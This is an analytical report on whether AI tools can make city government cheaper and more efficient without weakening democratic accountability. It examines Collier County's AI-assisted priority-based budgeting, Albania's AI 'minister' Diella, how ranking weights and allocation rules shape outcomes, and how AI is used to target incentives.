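# Can AI Run Cities Cheaply and Efficiently Without Weakening Democratic Accountability?

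## What it means for AI to guide a city, and what accountability requires

City governments decide which roads to resurface, which buildings to inspect and which households to help, and they never have enough money for everything residents ask for. In an AI-guided city, software is regularly used to help make those choices. The software is an AI tool if it learns from data or generates text, and then predicts, scores, ranks or recommends something. A formula that pays every district the same sum per resident is a rule rather than an AI tool, even when a computer applies it.

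Supporters expect AI tools to make cities cheaper and more efficient to run. Critics reply that the tools move decisions away from people whom voters can question and remove. The disagreement is hard to judge in general because a tool that helps a clerk find a file is very different from one that cuts off a grant.

### Who decides what a city spends

American cities mostly follow one of two models. Under the council-manager model, voters elect a council, which hires and can dismiss a professional manager who runs the departments. Under the mayor-council model, voters elect a mayor, who in many cities runs the departments and can veto the council's budget. English councils use other titles, but their paid officers also draft a budget, which elected leaders propose and the full council votes on.

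Each city department estimates what its services will cost next year and sends a request to the budget office. The manager or mayor cuts the requests to fit the expected revenue and puts a single proposal before the council. Much of the choosing is done by then, since councillors may never look closely at the requests that were dropped. The council holds public hearings, amends the proposal and adopts it, which gives staff the authority to spend. Staff then make smaller choices throughout the year. For example, the council approves a sum for road repair, and engineers pick the roads. Auditors check the accounts afterwards.

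Voters mostly act from outside this sequence. They elect the people who adopt the budget, they speak at hearings, and in many American cities they must approve large borrowing in a referendum. Some cities also run participatory budgeting, in which residents vote directly on how to spend part of the budget.

An AI tool can enter at any of these stages. It could score the departments' requests before the mayor reads them, or choose the roads after the council has voted, and councillors and voters see little of what happens at either point. So far, cities mostly use other methods. For *State of the Cities 2026*, a report for the National League of Cities (the association of American municipalities), Montes Diaz (2026) asked local leaders how they prioritise spending. Of the 134 who answered, 58% named a strategic plan and 54% a breakdown of programmes with performance measures, which resembles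 priority-based budgeting. Others named staff or consultants' expertise, formulas based on past data, or participatory budgeting. AI does not appear among the methods she charts. But more than half of the people in her survey lead places with fewer than 10,000 residents, so the figures are a poor guide to large cities.

### Four degrees of delegation

A simple way to tell how much a city has handed over is to ask what happens if no person does anything.

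When an AI tool only provides information, a person still has to form a view and act on it. Washington has tested one such tool, which makes the city's open-data portals easier to search, according to WSFL-TV, a Miami television station.

A tool that recommends proposes a choice, which takes effect only if a person adopts it. New York's fire department built one with IBM after a fire in 2007 killed two firefighters. *How New York City Can Use Artificial Intelligence* (Appel, 2026), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the tool's main component, FireCast. It combined census data with records from several agencies, such as a building's age, its past violations and utility complaints nearby, and gave each building a risk level. It flagged roughly 15% of the city's buildings as high-risk, and the department sent its scarce inspectors to them.

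The next kind of tool decides unless a person objects. The clearest example is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh and uses a statistical model to score calls about possible child neglect. The county investigates the highest-scoring calls unless a supervisor intervenes.

Finally, a tool may decide alone. City Brain, a system that the technology company Alibaba developed with the city of Hangzhou, China, adjusts traffic lights using live data, without a person approving each change first.

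Whether a use is acceptable depends on how much harm it could do and how easily that harm can be undone, as well as on the degree of delegation. A badly timed traffic light delays drivers by a minute, and engineers can reset it. A recommendation to close a library can do lasting harm, even though a council still has to vote on it. The degree of delegation can also change without a vote. A fire chief who has no time to look beyond the list will inspect whatever it puts first, and the recommendation has then become a default.

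### How widely cities use AI in 2026

City leaders' interest in using AI far exceeds their preparation for it. According to the National League of Cities' summary in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026), 96% of mayors report interest in using AI, but only 10% have assigned staff to it, and 9% of local governments have a formal policy for its internal use. Among technology leaders in local government, 38% say their organisations are not prepared to use AI safely and effectively.

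Actual use is also common, at least light use. The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain* reported on a survey by the Local Government Association, which represents English councils. The share of councils using no AI fell from 19% to 11% in a year, and councils used generative tools such as ChatGPT the most. The MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed 2,000 American state and local government employees and found that 46% used AI at work but only 17% used it daily. ICMA, the professional association of city and county managers, published those results as sponsored content, but the sponsor provides retirement plans, so it has less reason than a software vendor to inflate them. Croce and Siddiki, in *What Municipalities Really Want*, surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages, and concluded that many municipalities already use consumer AI tools.

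These figures count both drafting a letter and ranking capital projects as AI use. They support the claim that most councils use some AI, but they don't show how many use it to inform spending decisions. Accountability can matter even for the light uses. In a survey that ICMA discussed, 28% of respondents said that people rarely or never reviewed the AI results.

### What accountability requires

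The political scientist Mark Bovens set out a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

When a parks director closes a swimming pool, she has to tell the council why. Councillors can ask for the attendance figures, criticize her reasons, reopen the pool and press the city manager to replace her. Voters can do much the same to the councillors at the next election. If any part of this process is missing, the rest is much weaker. Councillors who can't question the director hear only her side, and hearings soon become a formality if nobody can ever face consequences.

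Now suppose the director closed the pool because a model ranked it last. She may not know why it came last. Councillors may have no access to the data, or the vendor's contract may keep the method secret. Nobody may face consequences, since the director followed the ranking, the vendor only supplied a score, and software can't be punished. Software cannot be the accountable actor in Bovens's sense, so a person has to answer for it, and that person may not know enough about the tool to answer well.

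Accountability contributes to legitimacy, the rightful authority of a decision. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, traced legitimacy to people's say in a decision and the good results it brings. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source between these two, the fairness and openness of the procedure. A tool that finds failing water pipes early improves results but gives residents no more say, and it weakens fair procedure if nobody can check how it treats similar streets. Theorists disagree about how far good results can make up for less say or a less fair and open procedure. Surveys can measure whether residents accept a decision, but that is a separate question from whether the decision is legitimate.

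### Proposals for a machine in office

A few people have proposed putting the software in office rather than deciding what to delegate to it. In 2024 Victor Miller, a library worker, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised that VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, would make the decisions. He would carry them out as its "meat avatar". Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) states that only a qualified elector can run, that VIC is not a registered voter, and that the ballot would therefore carry Miller's name alone. OpenAI cut off VIC's access because its terms do not allow political campaigning, though Miller soon had a second version running on the same service. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that Miller came fourth in the August vote, with 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%. He then announced an organisation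 to promote AI decision-making in public office, with humans as the legal and physical intermediaries.

If Miller had won, voters could have removed him. But if the council had asked for his reasons, he would have had little to offer beyond what the chatbot had produced.

Albania's national government went further. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as the world's first AI minister. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported his claim that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and free them of corruption, and added that the government had given no details of human oversight. Rama has since described a smaller role. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, citing the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as saying that the government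 delegates only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. Klan Kosova's *Qëndrimi për IA në OKB, Rama* reported that he said in a speech at the United Nations that the algorithm holds no mandate.

The opposition had asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated fraud. According to Digi24, prosecutors soon placed the director and deputy director of the state agency behind Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes accusations of rigging public tenders. The accusations do not concern Diella's own output, but they weaken the argument that software is incorruptible because it has no relatives to favour, since the people who build and run it do have relatives.

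Two court cases followed. The actress whose face and voice Diella bears sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed only to their use for the assistant on the portal. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported in March that a Tirana court had refused to order Diella's immediate suspension but let the case go on. In the second case, 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected the request on narrow grounds on 8 October 2026. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), it found that the decrees were not of a kind it could review in this way and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute between state powers.

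The court let Diella continue as an instrument of the prime minister, but its reasoning applies to any public body that uses AI. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that Diella is a platform without legal personality and holds no office. It also held that responsibility for whatever a public body does through AI stays with the official to whom the law gave the power, who cannot use the technology as an excuse. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional, according to the news report *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The prime minister must therefore answer for Diella, but the ruling leaves open whether he could explain a tender that it had scored.

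### The case for AI guidance, premise by premise

Supporters often promise both efficiency and low cost, but a city can become more efficient while spending more. Efficiency is the result a city gets for each unit of money or effort, whatever the total bill. For example, a hypothetical city pays for 1,000 building inspections a year at $200 each and finds 100 serious hazards. It spends $200,000, or $2,000 per hazard. It then buys a ranking tool for $50,000 a year, and the same number of inspections finds 200 hazards. Its bill rises to $250,000, but it now spends only $1,250 per hazard. If it also halves the inspections and the same share of them find hazards, it finds 100 hazards for $150,000. The council still has to decide, as a budget matter, whether it wants a safer city or a smaller bill.

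The most ambitious supporters want AI to do more than produce better lists. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Local governments could deploy AI for good. Here's how*, from a Harvard programme on urban innovation, presents an "Agentic City" redesigned around software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

1. Cities have to do more with the money they have. StateScoop (2026), drawing on the National League of Cities, reports that American cities are turning to AI to stretch their budgets as federal pandemic relief and infrastructure funding winds down, and 35% of the respondents to Montes Diaz's survey saw federal funds decline last year. The need is real. It is also an obstacle, because AI costs money before it saves any: three in five councils in the Local Government Association's survey named lack of funding as a barrier to using it.

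2. Cities already hold data that can show where trouble is coming. Appel makes this case for New York, and Data-Smart City Solutions (2026) argues that city leaders no longer need to wait for complaints. The objection is that records show what somebody chose to report or count. Appel himself concedes that there is credible evidence of manipulated crime statistics in some precincts under CompStat, the police system of the 1990s that made commanders answer for their figures. Federico Cugurullo, a scholar of urban AI writing in The Conversation, points to studies in which AI-made decisions penalised racial minorities in housing.

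3. Acting on those patterns brings better results for the money. Appel credits FireCast with reducing the number of massive fires. His figure is that, when the second version launched in 2013, officials reported that 16% of fires were in buildings that the department had inspected in the previous 90 days. That cannot carry the claim. Without knowing what share of all buildings the inspectors had visited, nobody can tell whether 16% is high, and an inspection that prevented a fire would lower the number.

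4. People can stay in charge while a tool guides them. Data-Smart City Solutions promotes "accountable discretion", in which AI and updated management rules give front-line staff more room for judgement. Cugurullo denies that the balance will hold. He calls autonomy a zero-sum game: as the autonomy of AI grows, that of residents shrinks, and he warns against "autonomous cities" that leave humans out of the loop. Memon, in *Would you trust an AI mayor?*, takes a position between them, expecting real gains but insisting on strong human oversight of any large-scale decision.

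The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Even if a city were short of money, had good data and correctly predicted where fires would start, its residents would still have reason to complain if nobody could explain or reverse what the tool did to them. Cugurullo's zero-sum claim seems too strong for tools that only inform, since a councillor who can search the spending records herself gains some control over the officials she used to rely on to search them. The claim is much more plausible for a tool that decides alone, or for one whose recommendations nobody has the time or knowledge to refuse.

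## How AI tools rank city spending

A council's main power is over the budget, and some AI tools now recommend what to put in it. They build on priority-based budgeting, which estimates the cost of each city programme and scores the programme against the council's stated priorities. An ordinary budget lists what each department buys. It might show that the parks department spends $3 million on wages, but not how much of that pays for mowing and how much for swimming lessons. Priority-based budgeting groups the same money by programme, so councillors can compare spending on each.

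City staff can do this work without AI. In Riverside, California, 55 employees took part in the first year of priority-based budgeting, according to the city's *What is Priority-Based Budgeting (PBB)?*. They identified 606 programmes, costed and scored each one, and reviewed one another's results. They also collected 168 "insights", or suggestions for using the money better. The goals for the second year included more consistent scoring, so departments had probably applied the criteria differently.

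### From the ledger to a ranked list

Riverside's partner was ResourceX. Tyler Technologies, which supplies software to governments, now sells ResourceX's software with AI built into every step. *Smarter Budgeting with AI* (Muniz, 2025), a Tyler presentation to a National League of Cities conference, outlines the steps. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, hosts the software, and its *How Collier County modernized budgeting to uncover $40 million in savings* describes how the steps were carried out in the Florida county around Naples. Both companies have a product to sell, so their accounts are more reliable on how the tool works than on its results.

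The tool starts with the general ledger, the government's record of what it spends and receives. It compares each department's ledger lines and staffing with data from other local governments to infer which programmes the department probably runs. In Collier County it listed 500 to 600 programmes, and generative AI wrote a description of each.

Next the tool divides the ledger lines among the programmes to estimate what each one costs. Part of a parks supervisor's salary might go to mowing and the rest to swimming lessons. Collier's departments then corrected these estimates.

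The tool also reads the council's priorities in its strategic plan and predicts how each programme will score against them. Collier's other criteria were whether the law requires the programme, whether anyone else provides it, how much of its cost it recovers and how many people it serves. According to the Collier County Clerk's *ResourceX Priority Based Budgeting Implemented for FY 2025* (2024), the county then sorted its programmes into 16 categories, one for each combination of high or low impact, cost, mandate and reliance. An expensive programme with little impact, which no law requires and which residents could get elsewhere, is the obvious candidate for a cut.

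Finally, the tool searches for similar programmes in other places and suggests what worked there. One suggestion for Collier was to use a different mulch on road medians, which would save $50,000. The clerk loosely grouped the other suggestions as raising or adding fees, using volunteers, finding sponsors, selling subscriptions, applying for grants, and sharing services with neighbouring counties or privatising them. Many of these would not make government cheaper for the people who use it. If a county starts charging $5 for a swim that taxes used to cover, its budget improves by $5 only because the swimmer now pays that amount.

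AWS puts the whole process in Collier at 90 days, and Muniz says three to five months is typical. The process is fast because the software predicts first and people correct it afterwards, so the accuracy of the results depends heavily on those corrections. For example, if a ledger line reading "contract services, $400,000" pays for youth sports but the tool classifies it as hedge trimming, the cost of both programmes will be wrong, and youth sports may not appear on the list at all. AWS describes staff correcting the predicted costs but doesn't mention a similar check on the predicted scores.

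Even a correct score estimates only how well a programme fits the strategic plan, not whether the programme works. If safety is a priority in the plan, street lighting will score highly whether or not it prevents any crime. A department that describes its work in the plan's vocabulary may well score better than one that doesn't.

A list of programmes and their costs gives councillors and residents something specific to debate, which a ledger rarely does. Olympia, Washington, also uses the method, and Muniz quotes its finance director, Debbie Sullivan, as saying that it helps the city explain what it does, why, and at what cost. In Collier, commissioners received a public report on the results in August 2024, three weeks before the first of two hearings at which residents could comment on the budget. Publishing a ranking before the vote can help accountability, but a ranking that only the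 budget office sees may weaken it, because the office can use it to cut programmes before anyone outside has heard of them.

### How the weights decide the order

Before a tool can rank programmes, it has to turn their scores on several priorities into one number. The simplest way is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by the weight of its priority and adds the results:

total score = (safety weight × safety score) + (housing weight × housing score) + (climate weight × climate score)

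The weights add up to 1. Suppose a council has these three priorities and must choose among three programmes, each with scores from 1 to 4.

| Programme | Safety | Housing | Climate | Total if weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total if weights are 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street lighting | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rent advice | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Street trees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

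With the first set of weights, lighting gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.5 and comes first. With the second set, rent advice comes first, even though the programmes and their scores are the same. The only difference is how much the council cares about safety compared with housing. Data cannot settle that, so whoever chooses the weights largely determines the ranking.

A small change in the weights can also reverse the order. If safety and housing are each weighted 0.4, lighting and rent advice tie at 2.2. If safety is weighted 0.41 and housing 0.39, lighting scores higher, but few councillors could explain why they chose 0.41 rather than 0.4.

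A wrong score can do as much damage. If the tool predicts a 2 for lighting on safety when the right score is 4, lighting's total under the first weights falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and it drops from first place to last. A budget office can easily test for this by running the ranking many times with slightly different weights and scores. The case for cutting a programme is fairly strong if it stays near the bottom in almost every run, but if its position varies widely, the council learns very little about it from the ranking.

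Whatever weights are used, the total score rates a whole programme, but councils mostly decide whether to spend a bit more or a bit less on it. Street lighting might deserve to rank first but already have all the lamps it needs, in which case the next $100,000 would do more good in rent advice.

### Money identified and money moved

A ranking frees no money until somebody acts on it, and published figures about Collier County often don't distinguish money the county could reallocate from money it did reallocate. According to Muniz, the county identified about 22% of its $673 million operating budget, or roughly $148 million, as money it could reallocate. His slides also list 22 other governments, identified only by state or province, that reallocated between 2% and 10% of their budgets, with a median of 4%. The amounts come from 2021 data.

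AWS's account explains most of the gap. The tool's first analysis found about $150 million in potential savings and new revenue, presumably the same money as Muniz's 22%. The county narrowed this to $40 million that it could act on soon. That is about 6% of the operating budget, well within the range for the other governments, and less than 2% of the county's full annual budget, which AWS gives as $2.2 billion. The figures still don't fully add up, because AWS reports that a further $123 million remains under consideration, which would bring the total to $163 million, more than the tool first found.

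The companies don't agree on what happened to the money. Tyler Technologies' *AI at County Scale* calls the $150 million "possible" savings and revenue and describes about $40 million as "already being implemented". AWS writes that the county had achieved the full $40 million by March 2024. Chris Fabian, a Tyler director, goes further in a sponsored article that ICMA published, describing the whole $150 million as "redirected resources".

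The county's own documents support the more cautious versions. AWS says the $40 million had been achieved before June 2024, but that month the county manager's memo in Collier County's *Proposed Budget Book FY 2024-25* (2024) still listed fees, partnerships and privatisation among the areas that staff would review. The clerk's account, from later that summer, described departments sorting the tool's suggestions into those already in place, those under way and those that might be possible one day. Some of the $40 million may well have been real by then, but the tool can't be credited with savings from measures that departments had adopted before it suggested them.

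The recommended budget doesn't show a clear shift from low to high priorities either. The general fund, which pays for most services that property taxes support, barely changed, from $687.4 million to $688.3 million. Local prices had risen by 4.5%, so the fund could buy less than before. Within the fund, the largest increase was $16.8 million for the sheriff's budget, and the largest cut was $18.8 million from transfers to capital projects. These figures don't identify a $40 million saving. The county's total net budget grew by $92.9 million, according to Collier County's *FY 2025 BCC Recommended Budget* (2024), the slides for the commissioners' workshop.

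Those slides contain one likely sign that a ranking was used. They show 31 positions in a "workforce prioritization pool", more than half of them from libraries and parks, and 27 new positions requested elsewhere, including 10 in code enforcement and 9 in emergency medical services. They also list libraries and museums as services whose level the county would analyse.

In September 2024 the commissioners adopted the budget and rolled back taxes for a second year, Swift (2024) reported in *County approves 2024-25 budget; no property tax increase*. Under a rolled-back rate, the county collects the same property tax as the year before, apart from tax on new construction. Swift puts the budget at $2.97 billion and the Collier County Clerk puts it at $2.11 billion, presumably because the Clerk's figure leaves out transfers between the county's own funds.

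The commissioners voted for the first tax cut in September 2023, according to *Conservation Collier and the County Budget*, a post on the local blog Sparker's Soapbox that draws on the Naples Daily News. AWS says the tool's work was completed in October 2023. Unless early results had already persuaded the commissioners, the tool could have contributed to the second cut at most, though Tyler credits it with supporting both. The clerk's records show that Collier's general fund tax rate stayed the same for 14 years before the first cut. Tax bills grew because property values did, so the common description of Collier as a county that had raised taxes for 13 years needs correcting.

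The restraint did not last long. For the next budget, the commissioners kept the tax rate level instead of rolling it back, citing ageing buildings and shortfalls for roads and stormwater, according to the Collier County Clerk. In July 2026 they again set maximum rates at the existing level. Collier County's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Tentative Budget* (2026) shows net spending up 3.16% to $2.27 billion, with 49 additional positions in the county manager's agency. This doesn't prove that the tool failed, since spending might have grown faster without it, but it is a reason not to expect a ranking to keep a growing county's budget flat for long.

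The most concrete recorded results are in parks. Gulfshore Business' *Collier agrees to assist state DOGE team* credits Collier County's work with ResourceX for two partnerships. A company agreed to pay $1 million to expand and improve pickleball facilities, and a local foundation is spending $6 million on 20 pickleball courts and other improvements. Residents get better parks, but the partnerships bring in private money for new facilities and leave most of the county's existing spending unchanged.

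Los Angeles County is at an earlier stage. In a budget briefing that mentions an initial rollout of "data-driven budgeting", the county sorts one department's programmes into essential services, public governance and administrative support, and separates those the law requires from the rest. Legally required programmes take up 62% of that department's budget, so the county could cut the other 38% without first changing a law.

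Los Angeles County's actual cuts have been less selective. LAist reported a proposal for 2025–26 under which most departments would cut spending by 3%, saving $88.9 million in total, more than $50 million of it through steps such as buying fewer supplies and delaying equipment purchases. The county's *Budget at a Glance* later listed curtailments of 8.5% for the same year. Tyler advertises its software as a way to end across-the-board cuts like these. A very large government is beginning to sort its programmes, but there is no evidence yet from the county that sorting them changes which ones get money.

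### What 32 municipalities did with their rankings

Vendors choose their own success stories, so a study with a comparison group is stronger evidence than any of these cases. *Priority-based budgeting* (Mitchell, 2023) examined 32 municipalities among the more than 200 local governments that have adopted the method.

He used difference-in-differences, which compares how adopters changed with how other cities changed over the same period. If adopters raised parks' share of spending from 10% to 13%, for example, while comparable cities raised it from 10% to 11%, he would attribute the extra 2 percentage points to priority-based budgeting. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may not be true if, for instance, cities adopt the method when a new mayor has already decided to cut parks spending.

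Mitchell found that the effect of priority-based budgeting depended on the type of service. It could be quite effective at moving money towards administration, development and quality-of-life services that matched the city's priorities, or away from those that didn't. It did not produce a sweeping shift from low to high priorities. He advises cities not to use it to move money into or out of public safety and public works, and managers not to pretend that it treats all services alike.

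The study appeared in March 2023, seven months before the tool's work in Collier County was complete, so it tests the budgeting method and provides little evidence about the AI features that Tyler now promotes. AI might change the result a bit, because a suggestion with a worked example from another city is easier to adopt than a low score alone. But AI mainly makes the ranking faster and cheaper to produce, and slow rankings are probably not the reason police budgets stay in place.

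State law only partly explains police funding in Kansas City, Missouri. The law requires the city to give at least 25% of its general revenue to the police, as KCUR's *What to know about Kansas City's funding for police, buses and more* (2026) explains, so a low score can't reduce the police budget below that minimum. A board made up of the mayor and four members whom the governor appoints controls how the police spend the money. But this year the council gave the police millions more than the state requires. It raised their funding by about $19.5 million, to about $364.5 million, while keeping the city's total budget roughly flat. Collier's sheriff did similarly well, although the general fund there hardly grew.

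If some services are protected from cuts, the others face larger ones. If a city must save 5% of its budget and 60% of the budget is effectively protected, the remaining 40% has to shrink by 12.5%. A library in that city may lose its evening hours even though it scored higher than a police programme, because the police programme was protected. A council that publishes a ranking should also publish the list of protected services, or residents will think the scores decided more than they did.

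### Who falls below the line

A city also needs a rule for turning a ranking into spending. The most obvious is a cut-off rule, which serves the highest-ranked first and stops when the money runs out. The alternative is a share rule, which gives every category a fixed share. Moon and Guha (2026) call these hierarchical and weighted prioritisation, and compare them in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* for services that go to individuals, such as housing places.

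In their model, there are B places, nobody can receive more than one, and policymakers have divided the people who need a place into categories. Everyone within a category has the same chance. Under the cut-off rule, that chance is:

(B − number of people in higher-ranked categories) ÷ number of people in the category

A result above 1 counts as 1, and a result below 0 counts as 0. Under the share rule, the chance is:

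(category's weight ÷ sum of all weights) × B ÷ number of people in the category

The maximum is again 1. If a category is allotted more places than it has members, the model leaves the extra places empty, though real agencies would usually give them to someone else.

An invented case with 100 places makes the difference visible. The weights for the share rule are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Category | People | Chance under the cut-off rule | Chance under the share rule |
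| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High need | 80 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Medium need | 100 | 20% | 30% |
| Low need | 200 | 0% | 10% |

Suppose that 20 more people with high needs apply. Under the cut-off rule they all get places, and the chance for people with medium needs falls from 20% to zero. Under the share rule the medium group keeps its 30% chance, while the chance for the high-need group falls to 50%. The risk of new demand falls on people low on the list under the cut-off rule, while the share rule confines it to the category where demand rises.

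Moon and Guha focus mainly on groups that the rule never mentions. They took counts of people in shelters in a large North American city in October 2024 and imagined that the city gave families priority over single adults for housing. Refugee claimants were more likely than others to be in families, so a rule about families also favoured them. When only 5% of the shelter population could get housing, the cut-off rule gave refugee claimants a 5.5% chance and everyone else a 4.4% chance, a relative gap of 26%. A share rule with weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults reduced that gap to 13%.

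A housing director sees the 26% difference as a gap of about one percentage point, while people in the shelter who are not refugees see that refugees' chances are about a quarter better than their own, although the rule never mentions refugees. Moon and Guha show how much the two measures can differ with a second example, in which one group has a 40% chance of getting help and another has a 1% chance. If a slightly larger budget adds one percentage point to each, the gap stays at 39 points, but the first group goes from being 40 times as likely to get help to about 20 times as likely. Very small budgets therefore produce large relative gaps that are not visible when results are reported in percentage points.

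These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't measure what any city has done. The shelter counts are real, but the allocation is hypothetical, and Moon and Guha chose the weights arbitrarily. The smaller gap under the share rule also depends on those weights. With a weight of 0.99 for families, nearly all of the 26% would return.

The share rule also has a serious drawback. In the invented case above, it gives 20 places to people with low needs while leaving 30 people with high needs without one. That is very hard to defend if high need means a real danger of dying on the street, and Moon and Guha do not argue against prioritising as such. They also mention lotteries and first-come-first-served queues, which are arguably fairer procedures but can be ethically or politically impossible when some people's needs are far more acute than others'.

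The choice of rule also matters for whole programmes, and it determines how much the weights affect each budget. In the earlier example, lighting, rent advice and trees might each cost $1 million when the council has only $1 million in total. Under a cut-off rule, lighting gets all the money if safety weighs 0.5 and housing 0.3, and nothing if those weights are reversed. If the council instead divides the money in proportion to the weights, the same reversal only cuts lighting's budget from $500,000 to $300,000. A council that isn't sure of its weights therefore has a good reason to divide the money proportionally, at least for programmes that, unlike a bridge project, can run on part of the money.

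### When complaints stand in for need

Both rules assume that the city knows how much need there is. Muniz includes demand for a service among the factors in a programme's score, and a city's most convenient record of demand is often its complaints. Many American cities collect non-emergency complaints through the 311 phone line and matching apps. These records are attractive for ranking because they are large, up to date and already digital. However, the number of complaints depends on both how many problems there are and how likely people are to report them.

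In a hypothetical city, one district has 100 potholes and its residents report 60% of them, so the city receives 60 complaints. A second district has 150 potholes, but its residents report only 20%, perhaps because they work long hours, speak another language or doubt that anyone will come. The city receives 30 complaints from the second district, half as many as from the first, even though it has 50% more potholes.

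The city has money for 60 repairs. If it ranks the districts by complaints and applies a cut-off rule, all 60 go to the first district. If it divides the repairs in proportion to complaints, the first district gets 40 and the second 20. If it knew about every pothole and divided the repairs in proportion to those, the first would get 24 and the second 36. Dividing repairs by complaints therefore comes closer to the right split than the cut-off rule does, but still gives more repairs to the district with fewer potholes.

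An AI tool can make this harder to notice. Suppose the city trains a model to predict next month's complaints and then checks its predictions against the complaints that arrive. The model may score very well because it has correctly learned that the second district complains less, but the test would not reveal the unreported potholes. The error can also reinforce itself. If residents of the second district see no repairs and their reporting rate drops from 20% to 10%, complaints fall from 30 to 15, and the model will treat the neglected district as improving.

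A city could correct the figures by dividing complaints by the reporting rate: 60 ÷ 0.6 gives 100 potholes in the first district, and 30 ÷ 0.2 gives 150 in the second. But it needs accurate rates, because even a modest error can change the result. If the city believes that the second district reports 30% of its potholes instead of 20%, it will estimate 100 there and conclude that the districts are equally bad. The city can't work out the true rates from complaints alone, so someone has to count the potholes, for example by inspecting a random sample of streets in every district and comparing the potholes there with the complaints on file.

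Potholes are fairly easy to count, but the need for a service such as rent advice is much harder to count because a tenant who fears eviction may tell nobody. If a council ranks whole programmes partly by complaints, street lighting has a built-in advantage over rent advice, since everyone on the street can see a broken lamp and report it without risk.

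## How AI tools decide whom to offer an incentive

Many city programmes only work if residents take part. A council can fund rebates for home insulation, but homeowners still have to arrange the work. If the city offers the rebate to everyone, some of the money goes to people who would have insulated anyway. To reduce that waste, a city can use a targeted incentive, which is a rebate, discount, reminder or grant offered only to residents whom a tool selects.

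### Who will act and who will change

A rebate achieves most when it goes to people whose decisions it can change. An ordinary predictive model estimates how likely each resident is to do something, such as insulate their house. It might give a high score to a homeowner who has just paid for an energy survey and a low score to one who has ignored leaflets for ten years. These scores aren't much help in deciding where to send a rebate, because the first homeowner may be about to insulate her house anyway and the second may ignore the rebate too.

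The city therefore needs an estimate of the treatment effect, the change in behaviour that the incentive causes. For residents with a given set of characteristics, it is:

treatment effect = share who would act with the offer − share who would act without it

Economists write the average effect of an offer on similar residents as τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. Y(1) is 1 if a resident would act with the offer and 0 if not. Y(0) is 1 if the resident would act without the offer and 0 if not. E is the average over all residents whose characteristics X match x, such as homeowners over 65 in old houses.

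Nobody can observe what the same resident would do both with and without an offer, so a randomised trial compares groups instead. Suppose a city picks 500 of 1,000 older homeowners by lottery and offers them a rebate. If 150 of them insulate their homes, compared with 100 of the other 500, the treatment effect is 30% − 20%, or 10 percentage points. Because the lottery decides who gets the offer, the two groups should differ only by the offer and chance. Past records rarely allow such a clean comparison, because people who claimed an earlier rebate were probably already keener on insulation.

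With enough data, a model can make this comparison for many kinds of people. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used a causal forest of 3,000 decision trees to study reminders to students. Each tree repeatedly splits the students into smaller groups, for example by age or grades, wherever the effect of the reminders differs most between the two resulting groups. To estimate the effect for a particular student, the method gives most weight to students who often landed in the same small group as she did. It then subtracts the success rate of those without reminders from the rate of those with them.

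### When a rebate is worth offering

Even a good estimate of the treatment effect doesn't settle whether to make an offer, because the city also pays people who would have acted anyway. If the city pays a rebate only on adoption, when a household actually buys or installs something, it should make the offer when:

value of an extra adoption × treatment effect > rebate × chance of adoption with the offer

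The left side is the expected benefit of one offer and the right side is its expected cost. A hypothetical example has a $100 rebate and two groups of 500 households.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt without the offer | 70% (350 households) | 20% (100 households) |
| Adopt with the offer | 75% (375 households) | 40% (200 households) |
| Treatment effect | 5 points | 20 points |
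| Total rebates | $37,500 | $20,000 |
| Extra adoptions | 25 | 100 |
| Cost per extra adoption | $1,500 | $200 |

A model that ranks households by how likely they are to adopt puts group A first. But 350 of the 375 rebates in group A go to households that would have adopted without one, so each extra adoption costs $1,500, compared with $200 in group B.

A citywide average can hide this. Rebates for both groups cost $57,500 and bring 125 extra adoptions, an average of $460 each. If the council values an extra adoption at $500, the programme looks worthwhile, with a net gain of $5,000. Offering rebates only to group B would raise the net gain to $30,000.

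Which groups qualify depends heavily on the $500 value placed on each extra adoption, which is a political judgement. At $2,000, group A would qualify as well. The rule also counts a rebate to a household that would have adopted anyway as a pure loss. The city does lose the money, but the household is $100 better off, and a council that wants to help such households may not mind.

The rule for reminders is slightly different. A text message costs the same whether or not the recipient acts on it, so the right side of the rule is the cost of sending one.

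### What the field experiments found

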